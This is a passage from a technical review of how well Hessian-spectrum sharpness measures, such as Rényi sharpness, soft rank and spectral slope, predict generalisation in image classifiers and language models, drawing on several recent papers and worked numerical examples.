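The fourth step reverses the direction of the prediction. For a fixed trace, the determinant is largest when all the eigenvalues are equal. For example, eigenvalues of 5 and 5 give a determinant of 25, while 9 and 1 give 9. The bound in step 2 is therefore loosest for an even spectrum, which Rényi sharpness ranks as the flattest. The final inequality can still hold, but it gives no reason to expect networks with even spectra to do better on new data.

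The paper's own measurements also conflict with the bound. Across six groups of networks, the rank correlation between ln det H for the whole network and the generalisation gap was between −0.20 and −0.61, whereas the bound would predict a positive one. The case for Rényi sharpness therefore has to rest on its correlation with the gap rather than on the bound.

### Correlations in 186 networks

Zhang and colleagues trained ResNets and a small vision transformer (ViT) on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, a set of 100,000 photographs in 200 classes. Within each group they varied the optimiser (momentum SGD or Adam), the weight decay, and the learning rate together with the batch size. This gave 30 networks in each CIFAR group and 36 in the TinyImageNet group. They computed Kendall's coefficient between each measure and the gap between test and training loss. For adaptive sharpness, the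 table shows the better of the two versions they tried.

| Group | Rényi, single layers | Rényi, whole network | Trace | Adaptive sharpness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 0.59 to 0.78 | 0.48 | −0.05 | 0.20 |
| ResNet-34, CIFAR-10 | 0.63 to 0.77 | 0.56 | 0.01 | 0.31 |
| ViT, CIFAR-10 | 0.45 to 0.79 | 0.68 | −0.65 | 0.27 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | 0.51 to 0.89 | 0.78 | −0.54 | −0.11 |
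| ResNet-34, CIFAR-100 | 0.62 to 0.92 | 0.79 | −0.32 | −0.03 |
| ResNet-18, TinyImageNet | 0.63 to 0.86 | 0.83 | −0.76 | 0.26 |

The coefficient for Rényi sharpness has the expected sign in every layer of every group, while the coefficient for the trace is never clearly positive. The comparison omits the top eigenvalue. The nearest substitute is the largest rise in loss within a fixed distance of the weights, which is the quantity that SAM reduces. Its coefficients range from −0.40 to 0.17.

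For each layer, Zhang and colleagues tried about 30 values of the order α and reported the one with the highest correlation. They gave adaptive sharpness a similar advantage by trying 13 radii, but the trace has nothing to adjust. This choice can't explain coefficients of 0.7, because with 30 networks and no real relationship, Kendall's coefficient has a standard deviation of only 0.13. But someone who has to fix the order in advance should expect lower coefficients. Zhang and colleagues recommend an order of 0.5 if the layer's spectrum has a separate cluster of medium-sized eigenvalues and 1.5 if it doesn't. In 1,451 of 1,630 cases, this rule correctly identified whether the order should be above or below 1.

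The mix of optimisers could also produce part of the correlation, as it could for the LeNet slopes. If the gap and the unevenness only separated all the Adam networks from all the SGD networks, the coefficient would be 225/435, or 0.52. Most of the single-layer values exceed this, but the whole-network values for the two ResNets on CIFAR-10 do not clearly exceed it.

### Why the trace points the wrong way

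A coefficient of −0.76 means that the trace ordered about 88% of the TinyImageNet pairs in reverse, so it is quite informative about test performance. Differences in confidence probably explain the reversal. Zhang and colleagues trained for a fixed number of epochs, not to a fixed loss, so some networks probably ended with a much lower training loss than others. Greater confidence would then flatten the minimum and raise the test loss, as with the networks trained with Lion.

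The Fisher-Rao norm, another measure in their comparison, supports this reading. It multiplies each training example's loss gradient by the weights, squares the result and averages over the examples, so it shrinks as the network fits its training data better. Its coefficient was negative in all six groups, ranging from −0.23 to −0.70.

Growing confidence should also make the spectrum more uneven. Suppose a ten-class network gives the correct class a probability of 0.9 on one image and 0.99 on another. The curvature of the loss with respect to the logits is then 9.5 times larger for the first image. Doubling the logits leaves the predicted classes unchanged and shrinks both curvatures, but it raises their ratio to about 120, so a few borderline images then account for most of the curvature.

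Rényi sharpness may therefore correlate with the gap in loss partly because both increase with confidence. Doubling the outputs leaves the test error unchanged, so this part of the correlation would not help identify the more accurate network. The coefficients are all for the gap in loss, so they don't show how well the measure ranks networks by test error.

### Harder tests, and training with the measure

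Zhang and colleagues repeated the test on four times as many ResNet-18s trained on CIFAR-10, with and without two further kinds of data augmentation. Mixing augmentation settings had weakened the correlation for Andriushchenko and colleagues' adaptive sharpness. Rényi sharpness of the last two layers scored 0.63 and 0.70, against 0.37 for adaptive sharpness and −0.54 for the trace. The Fisher-Rao norm, a measure of size, scored −0.72, so it was just as informative once its sign was reversed.

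They also report a strong correlation for the 56 vision transformers and 72 fine-tuned CLIP models on which adaptive sharpness had failed. For the CLIP models, they compared it with the gap only on ordinary ImageNet, not on the altered versions, where flatter models had consistently done worse.

Zhang and colleagues also built an optimiser, RSAM, that penalises an approximate version of Rényi sharpness. On CIFAR-100, a ResNet-20 reached 70.9% accuracy with RSAM, 70.7% with an optimiser based on adaptive sharpness, 70.5% with SAM and 69.1% with SGD. The standard errors are about 0.2 to 0.3 points, so the differences among the first three could be noise. RSAM moves the weights along the gradient, as SAM does, and differs only in how far it moves them, so its small gain is weak evidence that evenness itself helps.

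### How close is Rényi sharpness to the slope?

On an exact power law, Rényi sharpness and the slope rank networks identically. With n eigenvalues λ_k = λ_1 k^(−s), the shares are p_k = k^(−s)/Z(s), where Z(s) is the sum of k^(−s) from k = 1 to n. The top eigenvalue λ_1 cancels, which leaves

H_α = (ln Z(αs) − α ln Z(s)) / (1 − α)

The entropy depends only on s, n and the chosen order. A larger s moves curvature from later ranks to earlier ones, which lowers the entropy at every order, so a steeper spectrum is sharper by this measure. The table compares the slopes of the LeNets trained on MNIST with momentum SGD and Yogi, assuming exact power laws over 1,000 eigenvalues.

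| Order α | Slope 1.009 | Slope 1.198 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −6.22 | −5.80 |
| 1.5 | −4.12 | −3.15 |
| 2 | −3.48 | −2.62 |

Values for layers of different sizes are not comparable because they depend on the number of eigenvalues. With 10,000 eigenvalues and a slope of 1.009, the value at order 0.5 is −8.27, so adding eigenvalues changes it about five times as much as switching between the two slopes.

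Rényi sharpness is the closest relative of the spectral slope that researchers have tested against generalisation on several architectures. If the layers' spectra were exact power laws, its coefficients would also be the coefficients of the layerwise slope. Real spectra differ from that ideal in ways that separate the two measures:

- **The largest eigenvalues.** In a power law with 1,000 eigenvalues and a slope of 1.009, the ten largest supply about 5% of ŝ but 79% of Σ p_i^1.5, the sum behind Rényi sharpness of order 1.5. A change in those ten alone can therefore alter Rényi sharpness a lot while ŝ hardly moves.
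- **The small eigenvalues.** Rényi sharpness includes the whole spectrum, and at order 0.5 the small eigenvalues have a large effect. The slope ignores everything below the cutoff.
- **Layers.** The highest coefficients come from single layers, while Xie and colleagues computed ŝ for the whole network. The whole-network version of Rényi sharpness lost between 0.03 and 0.30 against the best layer in each group.

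Zhang and colleagues did not compute ŝ for their networks, so their results support the slope only indirectly.

Both measures also fail on an example from Wen and colleagues, where they rank a network that memorises its training data above one that solves the task. Rényi sharpness, taken over the whole Hessian, gives this ranking because the participation ratio is 100 for the memorising network and about 12 for the other.

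### Counting eigenvalues above the weight decay

Shoham, Mor-Yosef and Avron (2025), in *Flatness After All?*, measure flatness with the "soft rank" of the Hessian:

Σ λ_i / (λ_i + μ)

μ is the weight decay coefficient. An eigenvalue much larger than μ adds almost 1 to the sum, an eigenvalue equal to μ adds 0.5, and a much smaller one adds almost nothing. For the bowl with eigenvalues 9 and 1, the soft rank is 1.4 if μ = 1 and almost exactly 2 if μ = 0.0005. The soft rank depends on both the size and the shape of the spectrum. Multiplying all the eigenvalues by ten raises it, but those already well above μ contribute almost nothing to the increase.

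As the number of training examples N grows, the expected gap in loss approaches the soft rank divided by N, so a soft rank of 500 with 50,000 examples predicts a gap of 0.01. This holds if the network is calibrated, meaning, for example, that answers it gives with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time, and if its errors and its confidence are unrelated to the derivatives of its outputs.

Shoham and colleagues also answer Dinh and colleagues' objection about rescaling. Rescaling the layers leaves the loss unchanged but changes the weight decay penalty, so the rescaled weights are no longer a minimum of the total that training minimises. In the two-weight network with μ = 0.0005, rescaling from c = 1 to c = 10 multiplies the top eigenvalue by 50 but changes the soft rank by less than 0.03%. As μ shrinks to zero, the soft rank approaches the ordinary rank, the number of non-zero eigenvalues,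 which rescaling cannot change.

For networks that are not calibrated, the prediction has a second factor, the trace of the gradient covariance divided by the trace of the Hessian. This assumes that the two matrices are proportional, although Xie and colleagues found that their top eigenvalues sometimes differ by more than a factor of ten. The factor also can't be estimated from training data once a network overfits, because it falls towards zero on the training set and grows without limit on new data if the network makes confident mistakes. Shoham and colleagues conclude that the gap cannot be estimated in that case. They report that, for models that are not overly confident, their estimate of the gap was more robust than those from the other measures they compared.

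The soft rank and the spectral slope make opposite predictions. If two power laws each have a top eigenvalue of 10 and μ is 0.0005, the eigenvalues stay above μ until about rank 18,300 with a slope of 1.009, but only until about rank 3,900 with a slope of 1.198. The steeper spectrum therefore has the smaller soft rank and the smaller predicted gap. The same holds if the two spectra have equal cutoff eigenvalues well above μ. But Xie and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues expect worse test performance with the steeper spectrum.

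### Dimension at the edge of stability

Tuci and colleagues introduced the sharpness dimension in April 2026. It also counts directions, but it uses the learning rate η where the soft rank uses the weight decay. It ranks the quantities ln|1 − ηλ|, which are positive in expanding directions, from largest to smallest.

The classical Lyapunov dimension, which inspired it, counts the directions whose logarithms can be added in this order while the sum stays positive, plus a fraction for the next direction. For η = 0.01 and eigenvalues of 220, 10 and 20, the logarithms are 0.18, −0.11 and −0.22. The first two add up to 0.08 and all three to −0.15, so the dimension is 2 + 0.08/0.22, or about 2.3. Halving the learning rate makes all three logarithms negative, so the dimension is 0.

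The logarithms for directions with eigenvalues near zero are also near zero, so these directions come right after the expanding ones. In a large network, the dimension therefore depends heavily on the near-zero bulk, which ŝ leaves out and which is the hardest part of the spectrum to estimate.

Tuci and colleagues use this dimension in their bound on the generalisation gap and report that experiments on fully connected networks and on GPT-2, a language model, support the theory. The theory describes training with persistent noise, such as SGD at a constant learning rate, but many schedules, including the one Zhang and colleagues used, reduce the learning rate almost to zero at the end. Every logarithm then approaches zero, and the measure no longer distinguishes between final networks.

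### Whose tests the shape measures win

Rényi sharpness clearly beats the trace and adaptive sharpness in Zhang and colleagues' tests, which compare networks with the same architecture and dataset by the gap between their training and test loss. There is less evidence that it helps in choosing between networks by accuracy, and none that it beats the top eigenvalue. Experiments by their inventors support the soft rank and the sharpness dimension, but the three measures have not been compared on the same networks. Their predictions about the direction of the effect can't all be correct, because a spectrum with a few dominant eigenvalues is sharp by Rényi sharpness but can be flat by soft rank.

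Adaptive sharpness correlated well with generalisation in the 2021 paper that introduced it. Two years later, Andriushchenko and colleagues got less favourable results using larger models and more varied training. Rényi sharpness is now in a similar position to adaptive sharpness in 2021, because it has done well on some of those same models, but so far only in tests by the people who proposed it.

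## Does the slope predict test performance in language models?

Tang and colleagues report that the power-law structure predicts generalisation in a language model that is still training. As with Rényi sharpness, the evidence comes from the proposers' own experiments. The claim is also limited, because following one model through training is easier than choosing between finished models.

### The claim

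In their abstract in the proceedings of ICML, a machine-learning conference, Tang and colleagues write that the power-law structure of a language model's Hessian "can effectively predict generalization during training". They add that sharpness measures that often work well on image classifiers become "nearly useless" for language models. They are more cautious on a page of the ByteDance Seed laboratory's website dated 27 June 2025, where they write that the structure can "often predict" generalisation "in some occasions" and that sharpness measures "largely fail".

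The second wording implies that the prediction sometimes fails, but gives no conditions for failure. Neither abstract gives a correlation coefficient or names the models and data. In a summary for general readers, Tang and colleagues say that the power law relates to generalisation but don't mention prediction.

The abstracts also don't specify the predictor. "Power-law structure" could mean the slope or how closely the spectrum follows a power law. These were separate signals in the 2022 image-classifier experiments, where many badly trained networks had no meaningful slope. Evidence that a good power-law fit is associated with low test loss would not show that a smaller slope is too.

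### Following one model or ranking several

Language models learn by predicting tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Researchers save copies of the model, called checkpoints, as it trains. The most natural way to test whether a measure predicts generalisation during training is to compute it at each checkpoint and see whether it follows the loss on new text.

A language model's test loss usually falls for most of the training run, so any quantity that rises or falls steadily will correlate with it, including the number of training steps.

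| Checkpoint | Slope of A | Test loss of A | Slope of B | Test loss of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.3 | 5.0 | 1.1 | 5.2 |
| 2 | 1.2 | 4.0 | 1.0 | 4.3 |
| 3 | 1.1 | 3.5 | 0.9 | 3.8 |
| 4 | 1.0 | 3.2 | 0.8 | 3.5 |

Kendall's coefficient between slope and test loss is 1 within each model. But model B has the smaller slope and the higher test loss at every checkpoint, so using the slope to choose between the finished models would select the worse one. Adding checkpoints would not help much, because checkpoints from the same run are so strongly correlated that twenty of them are closer to one independent observation than to twenty.

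The training loss is a strong alternative to the slope for predicting test performance. When a model is trained on each text only once, every new batch is unseen data, so the loss on that batch already estimates the test loss without extra computation. Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025) note in *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better with Scale* that the generalisation gap of such models tends to be extremely small compared with the rest of the loss.

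The slope would be more useful if it signaled that a model had started to overfit repeated training text, or if it distinguished between models with the same loss. Researchers have tested whether the Hessian's trace can do the latter.

### Models with the same loss

Liu, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream*, trained models to predict a hidden word from the words around it. (This is not the Xie who wrote the power-law papers.) They generated the text artificially, so they knew the true probability of every word and could calculate the lowest achievable loss, which was 3.196 for text from a random grammar and 1.865 for text from an existing language model.

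They then compared models of 2 million to 730 million parameters whose losses were close to that minimum. The test was accuracy on separate "downstream" tasks, such as deciding whether a sentence contains the answer to a question. Models with almost the same loss differed in three situations:

- Downstream accuracy kept rising when training continued after the loss had levelled off.
- Larger models did better than smaller ones.
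- Ordinary training did better than training with an extra objective that was meant to damage downstream accuracy without raising the loss.

In all three, models with a smaller Hessian trace had better downstream accuracy. Differences in confidence can't explain this, though they confound many comparisons between image classifiers. Models at the lowest possible loss all assign the same probabilities to the same words, so their traces can differ only because their outputs differ in sensitivity to the weights.

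Liu and colleagues also proved that SGD with small batches prefers the flattest of these models. A short calculation shows why:

1. When a model's probabilities are correct, the covariance of the gradients on single examples equals the Hessian.
2. The average squared length of the gradient on a batch of b examples is therefore the trace divided by b.
3. SGD with a small learning rate tends to reduce that average, so it lowers the trace.

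Xu and colleagues found that SGD tends toward sharp minima when label noise is uneven, as it may be in language models. Their result assumes that the loss weights all outputs equally. With cross-entropy loss and a model that predicts the correct probabilities, the curvature is uneven in exactly the same way as the noise, so SGD tends toward flat minima again.

The theorem covers SGD, but the experiments used AdamW and simplified text. Liu and colleagues say that reaching the lowest possible loss on real text takes too much computation. Still, the trace was informative in their models, which seems to contradict the finding that sharpness is nearly useless for language models. Both could be right, because Liu and colleagues held the loss fixed while Tang and colleagues followed models whose loss was changing.

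### A bound that favours steep spectra

Finzi and colleagues proved an upper bound on the gap between training and test loss for "compute-optimal" models, which use their computing budget most efficiently by training on about 20 tokens per parameter. The bound depends mainly on

C = (N/D) × b × ln 2

where N is the number of parameters, D the number of training tokens and b the number of bits needed to store each weight. A model that survives coarse rounding needs fewer bits, so it is simpler and has a smaller bound. This is a modern version of Hochreiter and Schmidhuber's argument for flat minima.

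With three bits per weight and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the bound allows a gap of about 1.8. The training loss is around 2, and random guessing would give a loss of about 11, so the bound is informative but much looser than the tiny gaps seen in practice. Finzi and colleagues evaluated the bound with four bits per weight on the Pythia models, which were trained on a public text collection called the Pile, and found that it was tighter for larger models.

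The Hessian comes in when they explain why large models should need fewer bits. Rounding the weights raises the loss by an amount that depends on the curvature. For an allowed rise of Q, the number of bits is approximately

b ≈ log₂( Tr(H^½) / √(NQ) )

apart from a small term. Tr(H^½), the trace of the Hessian's square root, is the sum of the square roots of the eigenvalues. Larger models need fewer bits per weight if this sum grows more slowly than √N.

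That condition depends on the spectral slope. If λ_k = λ_1 k^(−s) holds for all N eigenvalues and s is below 2, the sum of their square roots grows roughly as N^(1 − s/2), which is slower than √N only if s is above 1. With a fixed top eigenvalue, a tenfold larger model would need about 0.33 fewer bits per weight at a slope of 1.2, but about 0.58 more at 0.65. Meterez and colleagues measured a slope of about 0.65 far down the spectrum of their language models, which is too low to meet the condition.

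The measurements by Finzi and colleagues do not settle the matter. They estimated the spectrum only for the smallest Pythia model, with 70 million parameters, so their data can't show how the sum grows with model size. They conclude that it grows more slowly than N, but their formula requires it to grow more slowly than √N. They also dealt with negative eigenvalues by shifting the whole spectrum upwards. A shift of δ makes each near-zero eigenvalue contribute about √δ, so the estimate grows in proportion to N unless δ shrinks as N grows.

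The weights of larger models are easier to round in practice, so the argument may be partly right. If so, a steeper spectrum should go with a smaller generalisation gap. That agrees with the soft rank of Shoham and colleagues, but is the opposite of what Xie and colleagues proposed for image classifiers.

### Sharpness in a model with 7 billion parameters

Kalra and colleagues measured sharpness at a larger scale without computing eigenvalues. They found the critical learning rate η_c, the smallest learning rate at which the next training step would raise the loss, and defined critical sharpness as λ_c = 2/η_c. The search doubles or halves a trial learning rate until it brackets η_c, then narrows the range, usually taking five or six evaluations of the loss in total.

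In the bowl with eigenvalues 9 and 1, suppose the weights are 0.1 from the minimum along the steep direction and 0.9 along the shallow one. The gradient is 0.9 in both directions, so critical sharpness is the plain average of the eigenvalues, 5, and any learning rate above 0.4 raises the loss. In general, critical sharpness averages the eigenvalues, weighting each by the squared gradient in its direction, so it equals the top eigenvalue only if the gradient points along the steepest direction. For optimisers like Adam, the average uses the preconditioned eigenvalues.

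Kalra and colleagues measured critical sharpness in saved checkpoints of OLMo-2 7B, an open language model trained on 4 trillion tokens of web text. It fell quickly at first and then rose for the rest of training, as they expected from the falling learning rate. A model normally improves during that time, so ranking these checkpoints by flatness would put most of them in reverse order. This may partly explain why Tang and colleagues found sharpness a poor guide.

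They also measured sharpness by how large a fine-tuning step the model could take before its loss on the original web text rose. When the new data were mostly mathematics, this sharpness was about ten times higher for the web text than for the other tasks. They then trained the model on 1 billion more tokens with different mixtures and learning rates. Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, was highest when the steps were large enough to leave the region where the web-text loss stayed low, while accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge and reasoning, was highest when the model stayed inside that region.

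The curvature measurements suggested a mixture with about 70% web text, and the best compromise in actual training was about 60%. Critical sharpness is a single number, so it gives no information about the slope. It could still serve as a sharpness baseline that takes little compute when testing the slope on models of this size.

### Different slopes for convolutional and attention layers

Calvo's identity s = αγ helps to explain another difficulty in comparing slopes across kinds of network. The slope is s, γ is the exponent with which a layer's gradient strength falls from its strongest direction to its weakest, and curvature is proportional to gradient strength raised to the power α. In one convolutional layer of a ResNet-18, γ is 0.91 and α is 1.88, which gives a slope of 1.71, compared with a measured slope of 1.72. In this layer, the second direction has about 53% of the first one's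 gradient strength and about 31% of its curvature.

Calvo found that α averages about 2 in convolutional layers and about 1.3 in the attention layers of a small GPT-2. If γ were 1 in both, the slopes would be about 2 and 1.3, even if both networks did equally well on test data.

The explanation approximates a layer's curvature as the product of two covariances, one for the layer's inputs and one for the errors passed back to it. If the main directions of both line up with those of the gradient, curvature grows as the square of gradient strength, so α is 2. Language models usually contain layer normalisation, which evens out the inputs, so the input covariance stops varying with gradient strength and α moves towards 1.

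Layer normalisation alone doesn't guarantee a low slope (α). A small vision transformer with layer normalisation had an α of 2.25 in its attention layers on CIFAR-10 and 1.74 on CIFAR-100. Switching a GPT-2 from predicting words to a two-way classification raised α from 0.73 to 1.59 in one type of layer. The number of possible outputs therefore also matters, so the slope can depend on the task as well as the architecture.

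The evidence is thinner for language models than for image classifiers. The largest model was a six-layer GPT-2 with 85 million parameters. Calvo lists α, γ and the measured slope side by side for some layers, but none of them is an attention layer. The GPT-2 layers among them have α near 2, while another table gives an α of about 1 for the same kind of layer, though the two tables may describe models trained on different tasks. The identity concerns single layers and explains where a slope comes from, so it is not evidence that the slope predicts test performance.

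### Measurements on models with tens of billions of parameters

According to Granziol and Juarev, Tang and colleagues worked with models of under a billion parameters. Spectrum estimates now exist for much larger models, but they can't yet give a slope.

The 2025 software package *HessFormer* made it possible to multiply vectors by the Hessian of a 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek model on a single server with eight GPUs. Most runs on this model used ten Lanczos steps, which return ten eigenvalue estimates, although the paper's introduction mentions hundreds of leading eigenvalues. On a sample of Wikipedia text, six estimates were large and negative, down to −82,222, and three were large and positive, up to 21,408. The tenth, 0.0145, represented nearly all the remaining eigenvalues. A slope fitted to three large positive values would be meaningless, whereas the LeNet slopes used 1,000.

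More Lanczos steps would produce ghost eigenvalues unless all the Lanczos vectors were kept in memory to correct for them. In a 1.5-billion-parameter model, several ghosts appeared within 25 uncorrected steps. For 70 billion parameters at two bytes each, 1,000 vectors would take 140 terabytes and 50 would take 7 terabytes, but the eight GPUs together hold only about 1.1 terabytes. Each multiplication also took three hours, so 1,000 would take 125 days.

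In their 2026 follow-up, Granziol and Juarev sped up each product by estimating it from the difference between two gradients. One product for a 32-billion-parameter model took 22 seconds on a small batch of text, compared with 90 seconds using the older package. But their run on OpenAI's 120-billion-parameter model again used ten uncorrected steps.

The difference method may also add errors. Calvo discarded such estimates because half of the curvatures came out negative when they should not have. Such errors can't fully explain the negative eigenvalues in large models, because *HessFormer* used exact derivatives and also found them. In a Pythia model with 12 billion parameters, the negative eigenvalues disappeared on a large enough sample of its training text but persisted on Wikipedia text. Researchers therefore need the training text to measure the spectrum at a minimum, and most developers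 don't publish it.

Adding up the spectra of single layers would need less memory, but the sum isn't a reliable substitute for the spectrum of the whole Hessian. Granziol and Juarev multiplied random vectors by the Hessian of a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen model, with and without the entries that link different layers. Leaving those entries out caused an average error of 94%, and the error was 121% for a 1.3-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on code. Slopes for single layers, like Calvo's, therefore do not add up to the slope of the whole Hessian.

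A proper test of the slope is more realistic on smaller models. Granziol and Juarev ran fully corrected Lanczos on a Pythia model with 160 million parameters, and the spectrum hardly changed when they used 30 times more training text. The Pythia models' checkpoints and training text are public, so researchers could compute the slope at each checkpoint for several model sizes and check whether it predicts the loss on unseen text better than the training loss does.
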